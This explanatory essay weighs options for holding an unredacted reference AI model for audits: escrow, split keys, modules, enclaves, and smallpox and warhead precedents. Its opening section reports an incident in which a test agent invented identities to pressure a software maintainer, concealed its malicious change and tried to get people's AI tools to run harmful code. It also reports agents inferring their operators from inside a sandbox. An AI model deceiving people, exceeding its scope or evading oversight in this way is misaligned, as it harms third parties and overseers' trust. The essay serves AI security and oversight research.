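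Whoever holds a dangerous model also has to run it safely, and the UK's AI Security Institute has published an unusually frank account of failing to do so. Its *Incident Report* concerns a test of AI agents. An agent is a model connected to software that carries out the commands it writes, so it can work through a long task without a person approving each step. In 122 runs, the institute set agents using seven different models to find protected data in two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practising attacks.

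The institute had deliberately switched off the developers' cyber classifiers and connected the agents to the internet so they could download the tools a human attacker would have. On the morning of 28 July, its security monitoring picked up data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff found that an agent had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source software project. They ended all runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert.

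A review of the 122 runs found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. Most came from one sustained effort by a Mythos 5 agent. It researched the software project's maintainers, invented several identities, and used them to press a maintainer to accept its code. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. It also sent people files and messages meant to get them, or their AI coding tools, to run malicious code. It publicly offered to collaborate with agents working on the same challenge, and later agents found and reused accounts it had left behind.

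The attempts failed, and the institute found no real-world harm from them. It concedes that some came close to causing harm, and that preventing it depended on the vigilance of people outside the institute. A human maintainer refused the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in an isolated environment.

Some of the causes were ordinary mistakes, such as a faulty prompt that in a number of runs led the agent to believe it could not solve the task without exceeding its intended scope. But agents also misbehaved in some runs with the right instructions. The institute had not told them not to deceive real people, because it had not thought this necessary with models trained to behave well. It had also accepted the risk of open internet access when models were weaker, and did not reconsider quickly enough as they improved.

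The institute later replayed the scenario and found, in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), that telling Mythos 5 the target was a real and unrelated person did not make it attack less often, even though it often replied, when asked separately, that attacking would be harmful. A custodian therefore can't treat a model's good answers about ethics as a security measure. This is especially true of a reference model, because the auditor may have fine-tuned away its refusals, which could also weaken its other restraints.

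The agents in this incident went online through a connection that the institute had opened. They did not break out of the sandbox, the sealed-off environment that separated them from the institute's other systems, and nobody stole any weights. The institute could audit the original Heron's virology knowledge without an internet connection, because neither answering questions nor fine-tuning requires one once the auditor has copied in the documents. An audit of hacking knowledge is harder to isolate, since a realistic test gives the agent tools and something to attack, but the institute could copy the tools in beforehand and let the agent attack only simulated machines.

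The delay in noticing should worry a custodian most. The unsanctioned activity began on 25 July, and general security monitoring raised the alert on 28 July, because nobody had built a system to watch the evaluation as it ran. In three days, an ordinary office connection of 100 megabits a second can carry about three terabytes, enough for a model with three trillion weights stored at one byte each. An institute that kept the weights on a machine the agent could reach, with an open connection, could lose them before anyone noticed.

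Agents can also learn a lot from inside a sandbox that appears secure. In April 2026, the AI Security Institute reported that an open-source agent called OpenClaw, in a sandbox on the institute's research platform, had worked out the institute's name, inferred who one of its human operators was, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. The institute had taken countermeasures to prevent this.

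Developers have had similar failures, including OpenAI in the same month, so the incident is poor evidence that governments are worse custodians than companies. The institute found the problem itself, published it, arranged for METR to review it, and paused its riskiest cyber tests. By 1 October, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the British government's cyber defence agency, it had tightened control of internet access, begun monitoring evaluations as they run, and changed how it designs them. It could then resume most of its testing, according to the AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

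Few private evaluators could call on a national cyber defence agency for two months of repairs. But a government institute that tests every leading developer's models would be an unusually valuable target for hackers. The Congressional Research Service warns that federal systems holding sensitive details about many models could attract malicious actors. It was considering a scheme that gives the government access for 30 days, whereas an institute with custody would keep several companies' reference models in one place for years.

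## The case for an independent escrow holder

An independent escrow holder would have no model to sell and no intelligence agency to supply. If one held the original Heron, the company could not end an embarrassing audit by cutting off the auditors' access, and a government that wanted to use the model for espionage would have to get it from a holder with no reason to agree. Businesses have long used escrow for software, and their contracts settle several of the questions involved in holding a dangerous model.

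### How software escrow works

A customer who licenses a program usually receives only the object code, which a computer can run. The supplier keeps the source code, which a programmer can read and change. If the supplier goes bankrupt, the customer may be left with a program nobody can repair. To guard against this, the supplier deposits the source code with an escrow agent, who gives it to the customer if the supplier fails.

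According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the standard contracts of NCC, a large escrow company based in Manchester, give the supplier 30 days to make the deposit. NCC keeps it until a "release event", such as the supplier's insolvency or a serious failure to maintain the software. The customer usually pays. A deposit becomes less useful as the software changes, so Escrow London's *SaaS Escrow Single Beneficiary Agreement Template* requires a new one after each software release.

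The supplier might deposit the wrong code, or only part of it. SitePoint's *Legalities 2 Software Escrow* mentions a warranty that the deposit is correct and will compile into the working program. The agent can also check the deposit. In its simplest check, NCC lists the files and tests whether they can be opened. In its most thorough check, engineers build the whole program from the deposit to see whether it reproduces the product.

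Even after the agent releases the code, the contract may allow the customer to use it only for maintenance and require the customer to keep it confidential. The agent typically resists any liability for the release, according to Kilpatrick Townsend's *Software Source Code Escrow Agreements*.

### An agreement for a dangerous model

Software escrow exists so that the customer can eventually have the file. Almost nobody should ever receive the original Heron, so its holder would run tests on the model and release the results. An agreement might contain these clauses:

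1. The developer deposits the complete model before removing any knowledge from it. The holder checks the file against the registered fingerprint and records its scores on a set of test questions.
2. The developer, a named regulator or an accredited auditor may order a test that compares the original with the redacted model. The holder may refuse only if the test is unsafe or has some other purpose.
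3. Scores, margins of error and a description of the method may leave the building. The weights, any altered copies and the answers to hazardous questions may not. The auditor may publish the scores without the developer's consent.
4. The developer pays for the whole term when it makes the deposit.
5. The holder destroys the copy before witnesses on a fixed date, unless the regulator extends the term.
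6. If the developer fails or changes owners, the copy stays with the holder on the same terms, and neither creditors nor buyers can claim it.

A 30-day delay does little harm with source code, but it would give Heron's developer a month to prepare a weaker substitute. The first clause also works badly for data filtering, because the developer would have to train an unfiltered model just for the holder, creating a dangerous model where none existed.

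Repeated deposits are harmless for software, but here they would leave the holder with a growing stock of dangerous models. The holder could destroy each original when the redacted version made from it goes out of use. If the developer has published the redacted weights, however, that version may never go out of use, because people can keep their downloads indefinitely. The fifth clause sets a fixed date for this case. The holder should also keep a single deposit for everyone entitled to order tests, because separate deposits would create more copies of a dangerous model that could be stolen. Morgan Lewis' *Contract Corner Source Code Escrow Part 2* (2014) contrasts "master" agreements of this kind with contracts that create a separate deposit for each customer.

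The third clause is strict because a large collection of correct answers about pathogens is itself dangerous, so experts would have to grade the answers inside the building. The holder must also erase any altered models left over from fine-tuning attacks. Auditors could themselves steal the weights. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) discusses using secure hardware or cryptography to verify audits, but notes that it is unclear how well such methods would prevent this theft.

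The public would benefit most from the tests but is not a party to the contract, so it can't pay the way a software customer does. If the developer pays in advance, it at least can't cut off the money after a bad result. Storage would cost far less than guards, vetted engineers and the chips for fine-tuning attacks. *Proof of Retention* estimates that storing a model of several terabytes with an ordinary cloud company costs a few hundred dollars a year, or about $10,000 over thirty years with spare copies.

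As with a developer, nobody could prove that the holder had destroyed every copy. But a holder who had recorded every drive that stored the model since the deposit could more believably claim to have destroyed them all than a developer whose training run had left saved versions across a data center.

The sixth clause reverses the usual release event. A liquidator sells what a bankrupt company owns, and a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train is worth selling. A contract alone might not bind the liquidator, so the developer may have to transfer ownership of the deposited copy to the holder, or a legislature may have to protect that copy. A developer's promise to keep old models would be a poor substitute. *Proof of Retention* recounts Anthropic's promise, made in November 2025, to keep the weights of every model it has released for as long as the company exists. A similar promise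 from Heron's developer would not cover the original, which it never released, and might end with the company. The agreement should also provide for the holder's own failure, by naming a successor or requiring the holder to destroy the copy.

Liability is the hardest clause to write, which is why the list omits it. When source code leaks, the supplier loses trade secrets, and an insurer can roughly estimate their value. If a thief used the original Heron to make a pathogen, the damage could exceed anything an escrow company could pay. Unlimited liability would then bankrupt the company and still leave the victims with very little compensation, while a cap would also leave them bearing most of the loss. A government could cover the excess, but it would probably want some control over the holder in return. The agreement should also drop the usual clause that excuses both sides from performing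 in wartime, since foreign states might try hardest to steal the model during a war.

### What others have proposed

Most published proposals for an independent body would have it assess models that somebody else holds. Mingyan Liu proposed one in October 2026 in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*. Liu wants federally funded research and development centers to act as intermediaries between AI developers and the American security agencies. Universities or nonprofits usually run these centers, which include MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

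Liu objects that under Executive Order 14409 the director of the NSA both helps to set the classified benchmarks and decides which models meet them. No outside expert can catch a mistake. If the NSA wrongly designates a model, the developer loses time and the country gains no security. If it misses a dangerous one, the developer may release it without the safeguards it needs. Developers also cannot check whether the agency treats their rivals the same way, which gives them less reason to join a voluntary scheme.

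The plan, which also appears in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026), has five steps:

1. The security agencies write the benchmarks, as they do now.
2. A developer volunteers a model. The Defense Department assigns the work to a center, and the developer gives that center "model access".
3. The center tests the model in an isolated environment and keeps full logs.
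4. The center reports whether the model exceeds each threshold, falls short of it, or leaves the question undetermined.
5. The director of the NSA makes the final decision, with the center's report on record.

Liu models the division of labor on FedRAMP, the federal program for approving cloud services, in which independent assessors examine a service and officials decide whether to accept the risk. The centers would need roughly $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year after that. They would start with about 15 to 30 evaluations a year.

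This plan covers assessment but not custody, since none of its five steps has the center keep a model after its report. Liu's argument about separating roles still applies to a redaction audit. Suppose the redacted Heron regains 40 percent of its lost score under attack. If the body that ran the test could also choose the pass mark afterward, it could call that result either a success or a failure. An escrow agreement should therefore require someone other than the holder to set the pass mark before the test.

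The centers would be more independent of developers than of the state. Their contracts limit outside work, so no AI company could become an important customer. But the agencies that carry out the order sponsor all four of the centers Liu names. The Defense Department, which includes the NSA, would receive the reports. Liu concedes that the centers are not perfectly insulated. If one of them held the original Heron, the center's funding might come from an agency that wanted to use the model.

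Two other proposals from the Federation of American Scientists would also leave the weights where they are. In *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026), Garcia and Siegel Singh propose a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, assign them to audits and charge fees to companies that opt in to fund the system. The clearinghouse could also decide who may order tests under an escrow agreement. The second proposal is for a national AI laboratory, sponsored by the Commerce Department, that would develop ways to measure and evaluate models.

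AVERI, a nonprofit that promotes outside auditing of AI companies, also favors access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal led by AVERI's founder, calls for auditors to examine versions with few safeguards and, in the most thorough audits, the weights themselves. They would work on company premises or in secure test environments that prevent them from taking the model and the company from watching the tests. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a 2026 pilot in which AVERI tested one of Google's Gemini models without seeing its weights. AVERI is not volunteering to be the custodian either. In *The Launch of AVERI*, Brundage describes it as a think tank that plans some pilot audits but is not trying to become the auditor.

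Under a 2026 forum proposal, each time a developer deployed a version of a model, it would publish the version's fingerprint as part of the model's name, run the safety tests inside secure hardware that kept a complete record, and place an identical copy in escrow. The holder would make that copy public once a condition fixed in advance was met, such as public models overtaking it on every risk the developer tracks. Anyone could then check the fingerprint and rerun the tests.

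The prospect of a public check might discourage a developer from faking results. Such a check would work reasonably well for the redacted Heron, which is already on sale, but publishing the original would be reckless. Even after public models had overtaken it on every tracked risk, the original could still be the best at something nobody thought to track, and nobody could withdraw it once it was published. If developers everywhere succeeded in removing hazardous knowledge, public models would never overtake the original on biology, so it would never be published. The check might also come years after people had started using a badly redacted model, so the holder would have to run private tests in the meantime.

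### Finding someone who can do it

Developers may refuse to deposit anything. Pinsent Masons observes that software suppliers are rarely keen on escrow and agree more readily when a customer is paying substantial fees or has ordered custom software. Few customers have such leverage over a leading AI developer, though a government could make a deposit a condition of buying its products. *Trustless Audits without Revealing Data or Models* (Waiwitlikhit, Stoica and colleagues, 2024) argues that a third party acceptable to both sides is hard to find and often too expensive. It proposes that the developer publish cryptographic commitments to its model and data, then prove the answers to an auditor's questions without revealing either. In principle, Heron's developer could use this method to prove that the original scored 71. But the developer would still hold the only copy and could delete it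 before anyone asked for further proofs.

Even a willing developer would have few places to send the model. NCC's vaults have locks, intruder alarms and fire protection, which are adequate for most source code, but they were not built to keep out a foreign intelligence service. An escrow company would also need a cluster of chips and people who can fine-tune a frontier model. Specialist auditors have only a few of those people. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that specialized nonprofits and government-backed institutes had only a few hundred full-time staff evaluating the safety of frontier AI. Apollo Research had about 15 to 20.

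A tester can be independent of the developer and still fail to contain a model. According to Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, a mistake by Irregular, an independent testing company, let Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reach the internet during a cybersecurity test. The model then altered another company's internal systems. Meta disclosed this on 5 August 2026, almost four weeks after releasing the model.

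Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) provides the best evidence that an outside body can host a frontier model. It announced in August 2025 that its Venado supercomputer was running OpenAI's o3 on a classified network. Venado must have had a copy of the model's weights to run it, but whether the laboratory had custody depends on who controlled that copy. The laboratory has the guards, chips and staff with security clearances that an escrow company lacks, but it also designs nuclear weapons for the American government. A holder like this would be independent of OpenAI, but choosing one would not answer the objection that a state might want the dangerous model for itself.

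A private holder would have the opposite problem, because it would probably depend on fees from the developers whose models it stored. Brundage and colleagues note that in other professions, a client that provides more than 10 or 15 percent of a firm's annual fees can count as a threat to its independence. A holder paid only by developers would need at least seven equal clients to stay within the 15 percent limit, or ten for the 10 percent limit. There may not be that many developers with a dangerous original to deposit. Payment in advance would stop a client from withholding fees over one test, but the holder would still want that client's next deposit. Funding from a general levy would weaken this incentive.

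More clients would also make the holder a more attractive target. A thief who broke into a store holding ten companies' original models could take the dangerous knowledge that all ten had removed from their public versions. The holder could reduce this risk by keeping each model on separate drives and connecting them only during tests. A developer that sells the complete model to approved laboratories can't do this, because its customers need the model to be running. Even with separate drives, the same guards and staff would protect every model, and an insider who could reach one drive might reach the others. Giving each developer a different holder would limit what a single theft could take, but it would require several organizations that can guard a frontier model, and even one is hard to find.

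## The case for dividing custody among several holders

Anyone who holds the whole original Heron can run it in secret, and one careless or disloyal employee can leak it. Dividing custody would remove that weakness. If five organizations each held a part, and no part worked alone, a thief would have to steal several parts, and an agency that wanted the model for espionage would need accomplices. The developer could not end an embarrassing audit by withdrawing. To check one another, each holder could also send an observer to every test and recompute the registered fingerprint when the parts were combined, so no single holder could easily slip in a substitute.

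The difficulty is that the parts have to come together, or at least work together, whenever someone runs a test.

### Any three of five

Shamir (1979), in *How to Share a Secret*, starts from a puzzle about eleven scientists who want a cabinet that opens only when at least six of them are present. They would need 462 padlocks, and each scientist would carry 252 keys. Shamir's solution uses curves instead. Three points determine a parabola, so to let any three of five holders recover a secret number, its owner makes it the height at which a parabola crosses the vertical axis, chooses the rest of the parabola at random, and gives each holder one point on it.

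Take the secret 7 and the parabola 7 + 4*x* + 2*x*². The five holders receive its heights at *x* = 1 to 5, which are 13, 23, 37, 55 and 77. The first three holders can calculate 3 × 13 − 3 × 23 + 37 = 7, and any other three can do the same with different multipliers. Two holders are stuck, because for every possible secret there is a parabola that passes through their two points. (The real scheme works with remainders after division by a large prime number, so that two points give no hint of the secret at all.)

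The holders could split the weights themselves this way, but each piece would be about as large as the model. It is simpler to encrypt the weights and split only the key, which is short. But a thief who copies the encrypted file can then wait years for three pieces of the key to leak. If the weights themselves were split, the thief would have to get terabytes out of three separate buildings. Storage is cheap compared with guards, so splitting the weights may be worthwhile for a model this dangerous.

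If any three of five pieces can open the model, the holders can lose two and still open it, and a thief who steals two learns nothing. The threshold also determines who can stop an audit. Shamir warns that requiring everyone's consent gives each member a veto, which can paralyze the group. Heron's developer could prevent a test that needed all five pieces by withholding its own. With a threshold of three, the developer needs two other holders to agree before it can start a test or block one.

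The holders can also replace their pieces from time to time by choosing a new parabola that crosses the axis at the same height. A piece stolen before the change cannot be combined with pieces stolen after it. But three pieces from the same old set can still be combined, so every holder has to destroy their old piece.

Dividing custody among five holders does not help if the developer secretly keeps an undivided copy. The developer might also hand out pieces that do not fit together, and the holders might not find out until the first audit. Verifiable secret sharing, a version of the scheme, lets holders check their pieces for consistency. The holders should still open the model once at the start and check its fingerprint, since consistent pieces could form a key to the wrong file.

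The choice of holders matters as much as the mathematics used to divide custody. Five American agencies would be little better than a single holder, because one order from the White House could collect the three pieces needed to recover the model.

### The model has to run somewhere

Shamir's example is a company whose checks need three executives' approval. A device combines their three pieces into a temporary copy of the signing key, signs the check and destroys the copy, so the key exists only for a moment. An audit that includes fine-tuning attacks can take days, and the decrypted model stays on a machine that somebody operates throughout. In a paper on confidential inference, Anthropic explains that the computation requires full access to the weights. A split key therefore protects the reference model in storage, but not from whoever runs the machine during a test, unless the holders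 decrypt the model inside something like a secure enclave.

Secure multi-party computation lets the holders run the model without assembling it. Each holder keeps random-looking pieces of the weights and calculates on those. The holders then combine their results into an answer, and none of them sees the weights. Some steps need little communication, but every layer of a language model also contains steps that require the holders to exchange messages repeatedly.

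The method works, but very slowly. *From Models to Services* (2026) cites a system in which three parties needed about five minutes to produce one token from a model with 7 billion weights. At that speed, 100 one-token answers to a multiple-choice test would take more than eight hours, and a single 500-token answer would take about 42 hours. That timing applies only if all three parties follow the rules, and protection against cheating adds overhead. By comparison, enclaves slow computation by less than 7 percent, according to benchmarks cited in *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

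*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems that run models under cryptographic protection. The largest model tested in any of them under conventional protection had 13 billion weights, while some commercial models have more than a trillion. The paper projects that a model with 70 billion weights would need minutes to hours per token. This projection is rough, since only one of the 1,891 possible pairs of systems had directly comparable results, but a redaction audit would be impractical unless the true time were far shorter. The projection also covers only answering questions. Fine-tuning, which an auditor needs for the strongest attacks, takes more computing per token.

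*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes a much faster method with a weaker guarantee. Participants cut the model into consecutive sections, and each runs one section and passes its output to the next participant. Periodically, they scramble the numbers that cross each boundary and adjust the weights on both sides so that the model works as before. A section stolen before a scramble won't work with one stolen after it. In tests on models with billions of weights, up to 10,000 rounds of scrambling did not change performance and added negligible overhead. Making mismatched sections work together required training on a scale comparable to training the model from scratch.

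This method was designed for groups that train a model together, so it should also allow fine-tuning attacks. But it has two drawbacks for a reference model. Holders who pooled their sections at the same moment would have a working model. Each round of scrambling also changes the weights, so the sections would no longer match the fingerprint the developer registered.

### Moving the dangerous knowledge into modules

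Another approach divides the model by subject, so that most of it is safe to hold. In July 2026, Roland and colleagues at AE Studio and Anthropic published one such method, called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). It develops an idea that Shilov and colleagues tested on Wikipedia, which is to reserve weights for a hazardous subject and delete them later.

A language model is a stack of layers, and each layer contains a large block of artificial neurons. GRAM adds several much smaller blocks beside it, one for each hazardous subject. The small blocks for virology, taken across all the layers, form the virology module. Everything else is the core. In each layer the program adds up the blocks' outputs:

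*output = core block + m₁ × first module's block + m₂ × second module's block + …*

Each *m* is 1 if that module is switched on and 0 if it is off.

When a training batch contains virology text, the program switches on the virology module alongside the core, and both contribute to the prediction. The module learns from every such batch, but the core learns from only some of them (half in the main experiment), so most of the specialised knowledge collects in the module. The core learns from every batch of ordinary text. In a fifth of those batches, the program also switches on one module at random, so the core gets used to working both with and without modules. The developer can later remove virology by deleting its module.

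Roland and colleagues tested this on models with 800 million weights. They trained the models on 16 billion tokens of web text, computer code and general scientific papers, plus about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a programming language that stood in for specialised code. Each module had 49.2 million weights.

Compute ratio compares a model's skill at predicting text with that of an ordinary model trained on all the data. A ratio of 1 means the two are equally good, and 0.5 means the model is only as good as the ordinary one was halfway through training. Deleting the modules lowered the ratio on the four subjects about as much as filtering the training data did, while general performance stayed close to the ordinary model's. With the virology module switched on, the model scored about 0.98 on that subject, so the complete network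 would make a good reference model. Filtering took five training runs to produce five versions of the model, while GRAM took one run to produce a model whose four modules can be switched on or off in 16 combinations.

The team then tried to restore the missing subjects by fine-tuning each model on about half a million tokens per subject, in up to 200 passes. GRAM resisted about as well as filtering. MaxEnt, an unlearning method that trains a finished model to be as uncertain as possible about hazardous text, lost most of its effect. The exact figures come from an earlier experiment on children's stories, in which models with 26 million weights had to lose topics such as alien encounters:

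| Method | Compute ratio on removed topics | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| Data filtering | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| MaxEnt | 0.84 | 0.98 |

The ratios are high even before the attack because a model trained on other stories can predict most of a story about aliens. After the attack, the model treated with MaxEnt was almost as good as one that had never had the topics removed.

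Like its predecessor, GRAM tolerates poor labeling. When the researchers trained models with 400 million weights with half the labels hidden, the ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 with GRAM and 0.85 with filtering.

Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion weights. GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering at every size, and larger models fell further behind the ordinary model on the removed subjects and regained less when attacked. The finding about attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because the attack used the same half-million tokens at every size while the training data grew with the model. Those tokens equaled about 22 percent of the training text on each subject for the smallest model, but only about 0.2 percent for the largest. Roland and colleagues acknowledge this, and expect an attacker with much more data or computing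 power to recover part of the knowledge. They also trained only one model per method at the two largest sizes, and they note in their blog post that larger models still predicted text on the removed subjects better than smaller ones did.

Nobody has shown that GRAM works in a commercial model. The experiments measured text prediction, not whether a model could help someone in a laboratory, and the researchers do not know how instruction training would affect the separation. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* states that GRAM has not been applied to any production model and that the company is "not sure it ever will be". It adds that some hazardous knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

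### Guarding only the module

If Heron's developer had used GRAM, an outside holder could store only the virology module while the developer kept the core, so the holder would have less to guard. In the largest GRAM model, each module had 351 million weights, about 7 percent as many as the ordinary model of that size. At that ratio, each module of a trillion-weight model would have 70 billion weights and take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight.

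There would also be less to steal. Over an office connection of 100 megabits a second, the core would take almost two days to copy, while the module, which would fit on a memory stick, would take about three hours.

A module does nothing without a core. It was trained with one particular core, so it would probably be useless in another company's model, but it works with any copy of that core. If the developer has published the redacted Heron, anyone can get the core, and a thief who takes the module has the whole reference model. If the developer has kept the core private, the thief needs both files. Storing the module and core separately therefore adds the most protection to closed models and the least to open ones, where outsiders most need to check the redaction.

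For a test, the developer should send the core to the module's holder, because the core is the safer of the two. The developer may object, since the core is its product. In principle the two could stay apart, with the developer's machine sending each layer's input to the module's holder and receiving the module's output. The largest GRAM model has 47 layers, so at 20 milliseconds per exchange, generating each token would take about a second, which is slow but usable. However, the developer could record these exchanges and train an imitation of the module from them. Roland and colleagues did not try this arrangement.

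A better reason to use modules is that an auditor never has to assemble everything at once. To check that virology has been removed, the auditor needs the core and the virology module. The hacking module can stay locked, perhaps with a different holder that has no ties to an intelligence agency. By contrast, the original version of an unlearned model contains every hazardous subject the developer removed.

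Locking up a module is of little use if people can easily make another. Roland and colleagues took a model that had not been trained on any of the four subjects, froze its weights, and trained a small add-on (LoRA) for each subject. With the same 40 million tokens of virology text, drawn from the public Europe PMC collection of papers, the add-on reached a compute ratio of about 0.95, nearly as high as the module's 0.98. Someone with the core could therefore have made a serviceable substitute from public papers without stealing the module. The module would be much more valuable to a thief if it had been trained on documents that are hard to find.

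### Two stocks of smallpox

States have shared responsibility for something dangerous before. After smallpox was eradicated, laboratories around the world were asked to send their remaining samples to two repositories, one at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the other at VECTOR, a Russian state laboratory in Koltsovo, according to the University of Nebraska Medical Center. The World Health Organization (WHO) inspects both. According to WHO's *Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research (ACVVR)*, the committee oversees all research with the live virus and the distribution of its DNA.

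WHO (2026) reported that inspectors who visited Atlanta in spring 2026 found nothing that needed immediate correction. WHO's *Biosafety inspection reports* lists 15 visits to the two sites since 2009, including visits to VECTOR in 2023 and 2025, when Russia was at war in Ukraine. So inspections can continue even when relations between states are very bad. But they can also lapse, as the list shows no visit to VECTOR between February 2019 and October 2023, although WHO is supposed to inspect every two years.

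The arrangement was meant to be temporary. A ten-member WHO committee unanimously judged that the danger of biological warfare or an accidental outbreak outweighed the virus's value to science (Kreeger, *Smallpox Extermination Proposal Stirs Scientists*). Defenders of the stocks replied that researchers could still learn from them. In 2005 the World Health Assembly, in which WHO's member states vote, decided not to destroy them yet (Tanne 2005, *World Health Assembly votes not to destroy smallpox virus*). In 2011 the United States and Russia still wanted to keep the virus while other states wanted it destroyed, a dispute that the newspaper Dawn traces to 1986. MyJoyOnline reported that Iran led the opposition and that the Assembly put off the decision for three years. In 2024 the Assembly endorsed keeping the virus, with another review planned by 2029.

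A reference model could easily be kept past its planned destruction, as the smallpox virus has been. The two states that hold the virus were the ones arguing to keep it, and each delay led to another. Shared custody therefore needs a fixed destruction date, as escrow does, so that the model is deleted if the holders can't agree.

The smallpox arrangement also doesn't divide custody the way a split key does, because each country has a complete stock and could misuse it without the other's consent. Two repositories for Heron would likewise mean two complete copies of a dangerous model.

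Inspection is also less informative for weights than for a virus. Growing a secret second stock of smallpox takes skill and a suitable laboratory, and could infect the people doing it. Secretly copying the weights takes one command and leaves no trace in the original, so finding the registered file on the right drive doesn't rule out other copies. Records of every connection and drive would help, but they come from the holder being inspected.

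### The trusted warhead

Nuclear disarmament offers a precedent for this comparison. When two countries agree to dismantle warheads, an inspector has to confirm that a sealed container holds a real warhead without learning how to build one. One solution is to compare the container's radiation with a template recorded from a warhead known to be genuine, sometimes called the golden warhead. NTI, a nuclear security nonprofit, considers proving that this reference warhead is authentic the method's most fundamental challenge. Heron's auditor likewise has to establish that a file labeled "original" is authentic.

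*Physical Public Templates for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser, Barak and colleagues, 2020) proposes checking warheads against a punched card. The country that owns the warheads measures one in private, sorts its gamma rays into 12 energy bands and punches the counts onto a secret card. The inspector then chooses a warhead, perhaps straight from a missile. A machine reads the card, displays its hash, measures the chosen warhead and shows only whether the warhead matches the card. If it does, both sides accept the card, and the inspector checks its hash at every later inspection. In trials, a 4.5-kilogram ball of plutonium passed all 100 measurements.

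Letting the inspector pick a deployed weapon guards against fakes, because a country is unlikely to arm its missiles with them on the chance that an inspector will choose one. If Heron's developer sold the original to approved laboratories, an auditor could do the same by taking the reference model from the servers that customers were using that day. If the developer never used the original, the auditor would have to be present before the unlearning.

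Other parts of the method transfer badly to AI models. Glaser and colleagues need the reference warhead only once, to record the radiation signature they use for comparison. The equivalent for a model would be its saved test scores, which do not show how it would respond to an attack invented later. A redacted model also passes by doing worse than the reference on hazardous questions, which a developer can achieve by training it to hide what it knows, whereas a warhead has to match its reference, which is hard to fake. Finally, deleting a reference model may leave identical copies, while dismantling a warhead leaves the host with one fewer.

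The host also keeps its warheads and its secret card throughout, so the inspector has access but never custody. The precedent therefore supports inspecting a model where it already is more than handing it to an international body. Even this limited arrangement has been hard to achieve. The machine that hides the measurements and shows only the result is called an information barrier, and Glaser and colleagues report that nobody had yet authenticated one, because inspectors could not confirm that the hardware and software were trustworthy.

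### Custody by several states

An international holder would need a building that rival states trust. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues examine how states could check one another's compliance with AI agreements. They think agreements to pool resources for a common goal can be verified today, because a shared institution normally gives its members enough information to see that nobody is misusing their contributions. They think rules about the computations inside data centers can't be verified yet, but could be after a few years of serious work. One of their schemes includes a data center that all parties have verified and that can run computations without exposing private data.

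Five states could assemble the original Heron at that center. Each would hold a piece of the key and contribute it only after its own engineers had checked the machines. The inspection would carry its own risk, which Harack and colleagues describe as a tradeoff between transparency and security. Engineers who examine a building closely enough to trust it also learn its weaknesses, and some may report to intelligence services that would like the model.

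The United States would probably object most, since it hesitated in 2026 even to let a British institute test American models. Giving it more pieces than the other holders could meet part of the objection. If it held two pieces, four other states held one each, and opening the model took five, the other states could not open the model without the United States, and the United States would need three of them. This might persuade it to let the encrypted weights leave the country, but it would also let it block an audit that might embarrass an American company, which is one of the abuses that dividing custody should prevent. If each state held one piece and any three could open the model, the United States would have to accept that other governments could open an American company's most dangerous model over its objection.

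The holders would also have to act faster than the World Health Assembly, which can go years between decisions on smallpox. When someone publishes a better attack on redacted models, people may already be using it on the public Heron. The states would need to agree on the conditions for a test before anyone splits the key, so that an auditor who meets those conditions can collect the pieces within days.

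## The case for testing inside secure enclaves

All the arrangements so far require somebody to trust the custodian. A developer that runs the test on its own machines can read the auditor's questions, and an auditor who takes the weights away can copy them. A secure enclave is a part of a chip that keeps data encrypted in memory and hides it from the machine's operator. Running the test inside one makes each side depend much less on the other's honesty. If the original Heron and the auditor's questions are brought together only there, the auditor never has the weights and the developer never sees the questions, even if it owns the machine.

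Hiding the questions from the developer makes the test much harder to cheat. Bucknall and colleagues cite the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which cars contained software that recognised the official test from cues such as the position of the steering wheel. Volkswagen could write that software because it knew the exact test procedure. Heron's developer would know when a test was taking place without having to detect it, but it could not prepare for questions it had never seen.

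A government would gain most from enclave testing, because an intelligence agency could put its secret questions to a company's model without any institute having to hold the weights. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, single out tests by government bodies as a case where this protection matters. The developer could instead hand over its weights, but Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a frontier model's unencrypted weights so that a test could stay secret.

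### From a key in the chip to a signed report

The protection starts in the factory, where the manufacturer burns different secret numbers into each chip. The chip derives a private signing key from these numbers, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If the secret numbers leak, a valid signature no longer proves that it came from a genuine chip.

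The chip encrypts everything an enclave holds in memory, using a key created when the enclave starts and destroyed when it stops. An engineer who read the memory directly should therefore see only scrambled data. Software inside the enclave also encrypts whatever it writes to disk.

Encryption does not stop a bad program inside the enclave from sending the weights to a website, so the users need to know what is running. As the machine starts, each layer of software, from the firmware through the operating system to the test program, is hashed by the layer before it. The chip signs a report containing these hashes, called an attestation. The operating system must be a cut-down version with no keyboard, screen or remote login, because an administrator who could log in could change the program after the chip had signed the report.

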